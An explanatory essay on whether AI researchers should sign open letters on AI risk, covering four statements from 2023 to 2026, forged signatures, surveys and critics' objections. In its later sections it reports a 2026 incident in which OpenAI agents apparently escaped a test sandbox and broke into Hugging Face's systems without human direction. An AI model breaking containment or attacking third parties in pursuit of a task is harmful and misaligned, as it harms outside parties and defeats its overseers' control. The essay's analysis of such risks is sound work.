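# Should AI researchers sign public statements and open letters on AI risk?

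## Four public statements on AI risk, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, AI researchers have repeatedly been asked to sign public statements about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Almost always, a small group drafts a statement, invites others to sign it, and publishes it with the list of signatories. Researchers disagree about whether to sign, partly because they disagree about the risks and partly because they disagree about what a scientist's signature on someone else's text should mean.

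In March 2023, the signatories of an open letter asked for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. Two months later, the signatories of a one-sentence statement ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2025, the signatories of a third statement demanded a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, asked the US government to help create the means to slow AI development.

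### The pause letter, March 2023

The first text, the pause letter, came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has worked since 2014 on large-scale risks from powerful technologies. The Institute had long experience with open letters. Its page *FLI Open Letters* lists 34,378 signatures for an older letter about autonomous weapons, more than the pause letter ever reached. According to the Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff drafted the pause letter in consultation with AI experts including Yoshua Bengio, of the University of Montreal, and Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, as well as the heads of several nonprofits. The other signatories first heard of the letter when they were asked to sign it.

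The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* is dated 22 March 2023, a week before the press covered it. The letter describes companies as being in "an out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. It raises fears about propaganda, the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and losing control of civilisation, all as questions and without using the word "extinction".

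The letter's proposals are much more specific than its account of the problem. It calls on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, immediately and for at least six months. Other AI research could continue. The pause should be public and verifiable and include every key actor, and governments should impose a moratorium if the companies cannot arrange it quickly. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. The letter also asks policymakers for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content, liability for harm caused by AI, and public funding for safety research.

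The letter does not define "more powerful than GPT-4". In its FAQ, the Institute suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a proxy, with the pause applying above a set threshold. It also conceded there that the governance measures would take longer than six months.

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March. By 5 May there were 27,565, according to a dated copy from the Future of Life Institute, and the published total is now 31,810. The May copy's sample of the most prominent signatories includes Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the AI researcher Gary Marcus and the economist Daron Acemoglu. A few research scientists at DeepMind signed, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind did not.

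### The extinction statement, May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that combines research with advocacy, published a 22-word statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It contains no probability, date or policy and is not addressed to anyone, so signers endorse a priority without asking for any specific action.

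The organisers of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* kept it short deliberately. In a preface, they explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared the concern. In its technical sense, common knowledge is a fact that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on. Researchers who worry in private may suppose that their colleagues do not, and a public list of names corrects them all at once.

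CIO Dive reported more than 300 signatories at launch, far fewer than the pause letter had, but the list included people in higher positions in the industry. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. It also names Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. Professors from Chinese universities and specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear technology also signed. No leader from Meta had signed. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, had not signed either.

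Altman's signature on the 22-word statement drew comment because he had criticised the pause letter for having too little "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Fortune (2023) remarked in May that the statement hardly contained more. That is true, although a statement that doesn't call for a pause has less need to specify where one should apply.

### The superintelligence statement, October 2025

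The Future of Life Institute released its next major text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. A preamble lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and lost liberties to possible human extinction. The organisers also borrowed the earlier statement's aim of creating common knowledge, in this case of opposition to a rush towards superintelligence.

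Unlike the extinction statement, this one demands action, but unlike the pause letter, it sets no end date. The prohibition could last two years or forever, depending on when scientists and the public are persuaded. The statement doesn't name a body to impose the prohibition or to judge whether its conditions have been met. It also sets no threshold for which training runs may go ahead, whereas the pause letter used GPT-4. Even prominent signatories read the statement in a mild sense. Although its text says "prohibition", Russell describes the proposal in the Institute's launch release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026, now dated March 2026 on the Institute's website), as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and as simply a requirement for adequate safety measures.

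The Center for AI Safety compared the three texts in its newsletter. It wrote that its own 2023 sentence was meant to establish a consensus about risk, that the pause letter asked for a specific policy on a clear timetable, and that the new statement combined a broad consensus with a call for action. It also reported an objection from the policy analyst Dean Ball and others that the new statement lacked any detail on how to implement a moratorium. Nine months later Ball, by then an OpenAI employee, signed the pacing statement.

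The coalition was much broader than in 2023. Bengio, Hinton and Russell signed alongside the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders, a papal adviser on AI, and Prince Harry. Some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, but no head of a US frontier AI company did. Futurism's *Steves Unite* listed Altman, Amodei and Musk among the notable absentees.

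Signature counts for this statement need care because anyone could sign and the total kept changing. Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported more than 800 signatories on the day of release, while the Institute announced more than 15,000 the same day. The Institute's newsletter for that month reported almost 65,000. An undated copy of the statement's site shows 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Institute's main website has shown 134,015, on an unknown date in or after March 2026.

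### The pacing statement, July 2026

The fourth statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came from inside the industry. It appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. OpenAI, which any slowdown would affect, helped to shape the wording, according to Altman's comments to reporters in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

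The signatories say the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. They argue that nobody can predict well how much that would speed up progress, but that there is a real risk that capabilities will grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They think society may therefore need "the option to buy time". They add that no company or country wants to slow down alone, because competitors would not, and that the tools for slowing everyone together do not exist. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

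They do not ask anyone to use those tools yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stressed that the statement does not ask any company to slow down at the moment. The pause letter's drafters appealed to the companies first and to governments as a fallback, whereas here employees of the companies appeal directly to one government. Neither document uses the word "extinction".

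On the first day, 1,134 people signed. The programmer akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a plain-text copy of the site's list, counted 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The signatories were a small fraction of each company's workforce. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduced an estimate based on LinkedIn staff numbers that, by the evening of 28 July, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

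The signatories' seniority made up for some of that. Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that OpenAI and Anthropic had also endorsed the statement as companies. Altman and Hassabis are not among the named signatories.

### Who signed what

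The table covers five people whose choices show the main pattern. A dash marks academics, since the pacing statement was for company employees.

| | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Superintelligence statement | Pacing statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Signed | Signed | Signed | – |
| Yoshua Bengio | Signed | Signed | Signed | – |
| Geoffrey Hinton | No | Signed | Signed | – |
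| Sam Altman | No | Signed | No | No |
| Dario Amodei | No | Signed | No | Signed |

All five signed the statement that makes no specific demand. The two chief executives signed neither of the statements that would have restricted their own companies' work. Amodei signed one other statement, which does not restrict current development. Altman's "No" in the last column should carry little weight, because his company endorsed that statement and helped word it.

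The division between academics and industry has exceptions. Emad Mostaque signed the first two statements as chief executive of Stability AI, which makes image-generating models, and later signed the superintelligence statement. Victoria Krakovna and Zachary Kenton, both DeepMind researchers, signed the pause letter in 2023 and the pacing statement in 2026. Musk, who runs his own AI company, signed the pause letter but not the superintelligence statement.

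### Checking the names

The pause letter's list of signatories was unreliable at launch because it included people who had not signed. The text leaked onto social media while journalists were under embargo, and pranksters added names through the open form. Gorrell, in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, found Altman and Bill Gates near the top of the list before the embargo lifted. By signing, Altman would have been calling on his own company to stop training its next model. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told Gorrell that both signatures were fake, and that the Institute had removed them and tightened its vetting. Altman's name then appeared again, and the rapper Ja Rule's apparently did too.

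Xi Jinping and LeCun were also falsely listed, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*, which relayed a Guardian report. LeCun said on Twitter that he did not support the letter. Several people working in AI told Gorrell that they did not trust any of the list, which was too sweeping, because a Reuters reporter confirmed that Musk and Mostaque had signed, and the Institute's president vouched for Bengio and Harari.

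The Institute stopped displaying new names while it caught up on its checks. It later vouched for everyone at the top of the list, but not for the thousands of names further down, so the total of 31,810 is less reliable than the list of prominent signatories.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety verified signatories more strictly, confirming each one by email or through personal contact. Altman and Gates, whose names pranksters had forged in March, signed its extinction statement.

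Of the people who signed the pacing statement on its first day, 267, or almost a quarter, are listed only as "Anonymous" with an employer's name. Anonymity protects staff who fear trouble at work, but outsiders have to take the organisers' word that these people exist and work for the employers listed.

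## What a signature says about the signer's beliefs

A person who signs a statement may mean at least three things by it, and readers can't tell which from a list of names. The signer may believe every sentence, reject some sentences but agree on balance, or care little about the text and simply want people to pay attention to the subject.

A signature on a short statement leaves less room for different interpretations. The extinction statement is only 22 words long, so it is hard to agree with just part of it. The pause letter made so many claims and demands that two people could sign it with few beliefs in common.

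### Why early signatories signed the pause letter

The most direct evidence of what signatories meant is *Why They're Worried* (2023), in which two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred signatories who had public addresses, along with nearly every early signatory from MIT. They received 37 contributions from 143 emails and interviewed 21 people, including retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

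Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not share the apocalyptic fears in parts of the letter. Few said they had signed because they agreed with all or even most of it. James Koppel, a software specialist and one of the strongest supporters, thought it unsafe to develop any system more powerful than GPT-4. He argued that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build one.

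Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document. He had signed because "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

Other signatories mostly wanted to draw attention to the issue. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but expected the famous names to give the letter public impact. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

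The respondents all agreed that companies were developing AI too fast, and none would leave the technology entirely to the market. But most did not expect a catastrophe, so a reader who inferred that belief from their signatures would usually have been wrong.

These proportions may not hold for the other signatories. About three quarters of the emails led to no contribution, and people with mixed feelings may have been more eager to explain themselves than people who simply agreed. The Future of Life Institute had also approached many of the early signatories personally, unlike the thousands who later signed through the online form. But the interviews show that some well-known researchers signed a text they largely rejected.

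### The common-knowledge argument

The main argument for signing a text, even one the signer only partly believes, is that experts can together correct a public misunderstanding that none of them could correct alone. The argument has four premises, each open to an objection.

| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| Many experts hold a certain view. | Some signatories don't hold it, and a list of names doesn't show how many other experts disagree. |
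| The public and policymakers do not know this. | Much of the public is already worried about AI. |
| A joint statement makes it common knowledge. | People learn that experts signed a text, but may misunderstand what the experts meant. |
| The text says nothing that the signer thinks false. | Some people sign texts with which they disagree, and readers assume that they agree. |

The 2023 interviews are evidence against the first and last premises. If most early signatories did not share the apocalyptic fears expressed in the letter, their signatures were poor evidence that many experts did. Vardi clearly thought that parts of the text were wrong. The argument is stronger if the view in question is only that AI development is too fast, since every respondent held that view.

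It is also harder now than in 2023 to assume that the public is unaware of AI risk. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a September poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Most Americans would therefore learn little from another statement that AI might be dangerous. But people can fear AI without knowing what experts think of it. An anonymous Anthropic employee who signed the pacing statement wrote beside their signature that many people outside the companies, including politicians, still suspect that talk of AI's capabilities "might be marketing".

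Policymakers may also need public evidence that experts are worried. A commenter on thezvi's post about the pacing statement, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, said that credible public signals give them cover to act. A minister who only knows privately that experts are worried can't point to that worry in a debate, but can point to a public list, even if the minister learns nothing new from it.

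A list of signatures may not create common knowledge of what the signatories believe. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, complained about the phrase "address emerging risks" in the pacing statement. He suspected that readers would think of current problems, such as models breaking out of test environments, while signatories might mean machines that eventually displace humanity. In reply, thezvi agreed that the wording was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and defended it because it let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks. Such wording helps collect names but leaves readers less sure what the signatories believe. The extinction statement has a similar problem. A policymaker told one campaigner that it could be read as experts asking for more funding for their own work.

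Even signatories can misread each other. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, wrote beside his signature on *Pacing the Frontier* that coordination becomes possible once everyone sees that "all the rest of us also think we need to slow this down". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic also signed, but wrote that he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Both men believe society should have the option to slow down, and the list of signatures can make only that shared belief common knowledge.

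### How many researchers agree

A list of signatories shows how many people signed, but not out of how many. The extinction statement had more than 300 names at launch, and we can't tell from that number how many people had declined to sign or how many the organisers had never approached.

Surveys are better evidence on this point because the organisers choose whom to ask without knowing their opinions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. On most versions of the question, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

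Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance can sign the extinction statement without contradicting themselves. About half of the respondents gave at least 5%, which would be roughly 1,400 people in this survey alone. On these figures, the statement's list of signatories at launch understated how many researchers took the risk seriously.

The survey's wording may have raised the numbers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey, has responded to a related criticism, that worried researchers were more likely to take part. According to its *FAQ*, the invitation did not mention risk, 15% of those contacted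 responded, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5%.

This is a good reply to the charge of biased participation but a weaker one to Dietterich, because people who have barely considered a question may be the most easily swayed by its wording.

A second survey, of more than 4,000 researchers, gives a very different impression (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). One of the team coded 3,718 answers to the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reported in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only 3.4% named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the impact on jobs. Another 4% named the alignment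 and control of AI, meaning whether AI systems will act on human values and stay under human control. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% of the researchers saw more benefits than risks in AI, and only 9% saw more risks than benefits.

The two results are compatible. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. Neither survey measures agreement with the extinction statement, which calls the risk "a global priority". Researchers can sign it without ranking extinction first among their own worries. The second survey is also weaker evidence of what researchers in general think. Its response rate was 4%, according to AI Impacts, and its answers date from the summer of 2024, before reasoning models appeared.

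More than half of the researchers in a more recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, as Sandle (2026) reported in November in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. This bears more on the pause letter and the superintelligence statement, which call for restrictions, than on the extinction statement. It suggests that wanting some restraint is now common among researchers. It does not show that most would sign a prohibition, because the figure combines people who want to stop with people who only want to slow down.

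Signatories are self-selected, and self-selected groups can differ greatly from the profession. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that put a version of the extinction question to people attending an event at Harvard. Their median answer before the event was in the 40% to 60% range, against 5% among AI researchers in 2023. Differences in wording and more than two years of AI progress may explain part of the gap. Still, the audience's answers would have been a very poor guide to expert opinion.

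### Refusing a text one largely agrees with

Some people who share a statement's main view refuse to sign it. In 2025, campaigners privately circulated a short statement supporting a ban on superintelligence. They aimed it mainly at people who had researched AI alignment or how to prevent AI catastrophes, mostly outside the frontier AI companies. Several agreed that a ban was desirable but declined to sign, and the campaigners published these people's reasons along with their own replies.

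Many of the reasons concerned wording. Some people found a term ambiguous, preferred their own phrasing, or wanted the statement to mention a risk they especially cared about. The campaigners replied that almost everyone has a favourite wording and that each addition would drive someone else away. Changing the text would also mean going back to everyone who had already signed. They distinguished the precise language experts need to think about a problem from the memorable sentence the public needs.

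Others worried about the policy itself, because they did not want a permanent ban or saw no mechanism for lifting one. The campaigners answered that no ban is permanent, since politicians can overturn it, and that they wanted one about as durable as the bans on human cloning and ozone-depleting chemicals. They conceded that a ban might outlast its purpose. Some people felt that researchers should report facts and leave policy alone. The campaigners replied that policymakers need clear signals from experts before making difficult decisions, and that staying silent also has effects.

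A third group had tactical doubts and wanted to save the AI safety community's limited political influence, perhaps until a catastrophe made the public more receptive. The campaigners argued that a crisis helps only people who have prepared for it, and that the extinction statement was still useful in conversations two years later.

These are reasonable answers to people who doubt that signing would help, but they are less convincing to people who think the text is inaccurate. The campaigners accepted that people have a good reason not to sign a statement that fails to capture their views, even if they strongly agree with its core. But they also suggested a looser standard, writing that "the sky is blue" is not strictly true but would be true enough if powerful people were insisting that the sky was green. Readers of a statement may not know about this standard, and will hold signatories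 to its exact wording.

One man refused to sign the 2023 pause letter because he disagreed with its recommendation and feared that signing could make people distrust his later public statements. He imagined that the pause went ahead and that the companies then announced protocols that supposedly made their systems safe. If he objected that no such protocols existed, people could ask why he had signed a letter implying that six months was enough to find them. When someone pointed out that the letter said "at least" six months, he admitted that he had misread it but still refused to sign, because he also objected to its threat of a government moratorium.

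He liked a good part of the letter but did not sign it, whereas Vardi signed despite disagreeing with almost every line. Whether someone signs can depend as much on their standards for signing as on their beliefs.

A commenter on the 2025 exchange suggested reducing such refusals by asking the most important researchers, before the wording was fixed, what they would be willing to sign. He compared this with how scientific bodies write position statements, redrafting until nobody has a major objection, and believed that the extinction statement had come about in a similar way. This would have helped the many signatories of the pause letter who first saw it in finished form. However, redrafting to meet everyone's objections may leave a statement with very little content.

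### Signing on condition that others sign

Some of the people who declined to sign in 2025 didn't want to stand out. The campaigners suggested that these people could promise to sign once a certain number of colleagues had. An invented example shows how much such conditions can matter. Ten researchers, A to J, all agree with a statement, but each waits for a certain number of others to sign first.

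| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original thresholds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| After B changes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

With the original thresholds, A signs first. That is enough for B, whose signature is enough for C, and so on until all ten have signed. Now suppose B becomes slightly more cautious and waits for two signatures instead of one. Then only A signs, because everyone else is waiting for at least two. An outsider would see unanimous support in the first case and one eccentric in the second, although the ten researchers agree with the statement just as much in both cases.

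With the second list, an organiser could still get all ten signatures by collecting the conditions in private and publishing the names together. Each researcher would then have nine co-signers, and nobody required more than nine. This only works for researchers who agree with the text but fear exposure, because those who think it is false have no reason to sign, however many others do.

### Adding a comment to a signature

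The organisers of the pacing statement let signatories publish personal comments beside their names, and 70 people did so on the first day. Some used their comments to limit what they were endorsing. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, wrote on *Pacing the Frontier* that deliberately pacing AI would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good. He signed because he would rather governments or companies plan any such attempt than improvise it in a crisis. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his signature "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because he distrusts what governments might do with such a powerful technology. Lauren Deason of Meta wanted much more clarity about what pacing the frontier would mean.

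Others went much further than the statement. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic just linked to an essay detailing his views.

Comments like these largely solve the problem for signers. If Vardi had been able to add one in March 2023, he could have published his disagreements next to his name instead of explaining them to a student a month later. Comments help readers less, because about 94% of the first day's signatories didn't leave one, and a headline about a thousand signatures has no room for the caveats of those who did.

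Robert O'Callahan (2026), a software engineer at Google, wrote in a blog post, *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, that he had signed the pacing statement "for a very simple reason: I agree with the statement". He thought everyone he knew on the list was sincere too, and that some critics look for hidden motives because it would be disturbing if the signatories meant what they said. He expected a trustworthy agreement with China to be very difficult to build, but thought governments had to try. The pacing statement is easier to agree with fully than the pause letter, because its signatories ask for much less.

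## Whether the letters misstate the risks

A researcher can agree with every word of a statement and still sign something inaccurate. Critics have made contradictory accusations of inaccuracy against the drafters, partly because the critics have different faults in mind. A statement can make a false claim or leave out something the reader needed to know. It can also mislead through emphasis even if every sentence is true, as when a doctor describes a rare side effect at length and never mentions the common ones.

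LeCun says the central claim about danger is false. AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as bias and labour exploitation, object mostly to the letters' emphasis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, objects to what the pause letter leaves out. People who find the short statements vague complain that nobody can say what would make the statements wrong.

### Whether the danger is real

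After pranksters added LeCun's name to the pause letter, he tweeted, "Nope. I did not sign this letter. I disagree with its premise." He later deleted the tweet, according to IoT World Today's *Musk, Wozniak Support Pausing the Training of 'Powerful' AI*. In April 2023 he argued against the pause in an online discussion with Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI. ETCentric's *Mixed Reactions to 'Pause' on AI Models Larger than GPT-4* reported that Ng thought AI able to do any intellectual task a human can was 30 to 50 years away, so he saw no point in a six-month pause. LeCun compared the proposal to inventing the seat belt before the car. In June he expanded on this argument, Fortune (2023) reported, saying that nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe because nobody had invented one, yet turbojets eventually became very reliable.

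These arguments are that the danger is distant and that safety work has to wait for the technology, and neither shows that the danger is unreal. The turbojet comparison is weakest for extinction, the risk that matters most, because engineers made aircraft safer partly by investigating crashes, and nobody would be left to investigate an extinction. Ng's estimate has also become hard to rely on, since leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, according to the 2026 pacing statement.

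LeCun, who has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs, now goes further and says he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He gave some of his reasons in Seoul on 12 October (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He said that outside mathematics and software development, current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated. He also expects progress to come gradually across many fields, so no superhuman AI could suddenly appear and rule humanity.

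The exception for mathematics and software is large because much of AI research consists of those two activities. The signatories of the pacing statement fear that automating AI research could make progress much less gradual.

Russell defended the pause letter in the Guardian on 2 April 2023, under a headline that AI "must be controlled". According to CHAI's *AI has much to offer humanity. It could also wreak terrible harm* (2023), a summary from his own research centre, he argued that systems with abilities beyond human capacity were already loose, and that governments would have to step in if the big technology companies refused to see the risks.

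The incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 bear on this question of control. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a person directing the attack. LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about such incidents, which he called "totally preventable". He said the agents had done what people asked of them, but the sandboxes (isolated environments meant to contain them) were "leaky and horribly designed".

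He may well be right about the cause, but his explanation does little to weaken Russell's case. A machine can be dangerous without disobeying anyone, because it can pursue its assigned task by means that nobody wanted, such as breaking into a stranger's computers. And if a leading company failed to prevent something preventable, that supports the pause letter's claim that developers cannot reliably control their systems.

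The incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction. An agent that can break into one company may be unable to overpower people who are actively trying to stop it, and may never try. Someone who already gave extinction a 5% chance has reason to raise that estimate a little, because containment proved weaker than they might have hoped. But asking for better sandboxes is a reasonable response for someone who gave extinction almost no chance.

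Neither of the 2023 texts depends on catastrophe being likely, however. The Future of Life Institute conceded in its FAQ that it might be wrong to expect human-level AI soon, but argued that the consequences would be profound if it was right. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, similarly defended the pause letter by arguing that it is sensible to consider unlikely events with devastating effects. To show that the extinction statement is mistaken, LeCun would need to show that the risk is negligible, not just remote.

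### Whether the letters describe the wrong harms

Some of the angriest replies to the pause letter came from researchers whose work it cited. Its first citation is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. On 31 March 2023, the four published a response, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, through Gebru's research institute, DAIR. They wrote that the harms of AI are already present and come from the people and companies deploying it, so regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

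Critics of the open letter calling for a pause on AI development listed current dangers: worker exploitation and data theft, the explosion of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands (quoted in PC Gamer, *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*). They agreed with some of the letter's proposals but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. They also argued that describing AI systems as if they were people shifts responsibility away from their builders (reproduced in Axbom, 2023).

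The pause letter does contain such language, including a question about whether to "let machines flood our information channels". But the text in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) also addresses the builders' responsibility, saying that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, made this criticism in the most detail in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed that misinformation, work and safety were three of the main areas of risk, but thought the letter focused on the speculative version of each.

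| Risk in the pause letter | Risk they thought more pressing | Their evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Machines flood the media with propaganda | People rely on AI tools that make mistakes | CNET found errors in 41 of 77 articles drafted with an automated tool |
| AI automates all jobs | Companies gain power at workers' expense | Workers who filtered toxic content for ChatGPT earned less than $2 an hour |
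| Nonhuman minds replace people | Hackers exploit AI products | Users had extracted confidential details from almost every released chatbot |

On propaganda, for example, they argued that distributing disinformation is harder than writing it, so making it easier to write would change little. They also thought a pause was the wrong remedy, because it would not affect models already in use and people could already run a capable compressed model on a 2020 laptop. They preferred to regulate AI through product safety and consumer protection.

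In 2023 this was a reasonable criticism of the letter's emphasis, though "ignores" was too strong, since the letter's demands included watermarks for synthetic content and liability for harm. In the last row of the table, Kapoor and Narayanan called security a real risk and loss of control a speculative one. They were right that security would soon matter a great deal, but the security breach in the Hugging Face incident was also a loss of control over AI agents.

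The Future of Life Institute replied in its FAQ that present and future harms "are not mutually exclusive challenges". It described discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power and damage to workers as deeply concerning, and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act. These statements are good evidence of the Institute's priorities, but they don't change what the letter said. The FAQ appeared after many people had signed, and the Institute noted that it did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views. The philosopher Émile Torres complained in Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* that the letter didn't acknowledge the harm that companies like OpenAI had already done.

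The extinction statement drew a similar objection on the day it appeared. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. In their view, if the signatories thought that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. But most signatories probably thought the danger was further off, in which case inequality and the abuse of AI by governments and companies deserved more attention.

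There is a position between these two. A danger ten years away is urgent today if preventing it will take ten years. The statement also calls extinction risk one global priority among others, which leaves room for present harms. Still, Lazar and colleagues had a point about emphasis, because a policymaker who read only the 22-word statement would learn nothing about those harms.

A statement can address both present harms and future risks. VentureBeat reported that Gebru signed another statement about AI harms in 2023. When Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, shared it, she cited a working group's view that present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" both needed urgent attention.

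### The dispute over citations

The pause letter cites 12 pieces of research to support its claim that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" pose profound risks. Four experts expressed concern about the use of their work, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. One was Mitchell, who said the drafters had treated "a lot of questionable ideas as a given". Another was Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, a co-author of *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022). That paper argues that AI already in use could worsen other threats to humanity, for instance by influencing decisions about climate change or nuclear war. She told Reuters that AI could do this without matching human intelligence.

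Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, replied that citing researchers implies only that they endorse the sentence in question, not the whole letter. That standard is fair, but the citations don't meet it well. The sentence is about AI that competes with human intelligence, whereas Dori-Hacohen argues that the danger doesn't depend on such AI. Her paper supports the claim that AI poses profound risks, but not the letter's account of which AI poses them. Hendrycks, whose work the letter also cited, had no such complaint.

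This is the easiest kind of misstatement for a potential signatory to check, because they can ask the cited researchers or at least read the abstracts.

### Whether extinction warnings distract people

The AI ethics researchers also predict that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three preregistered online experiments with a total of 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons.

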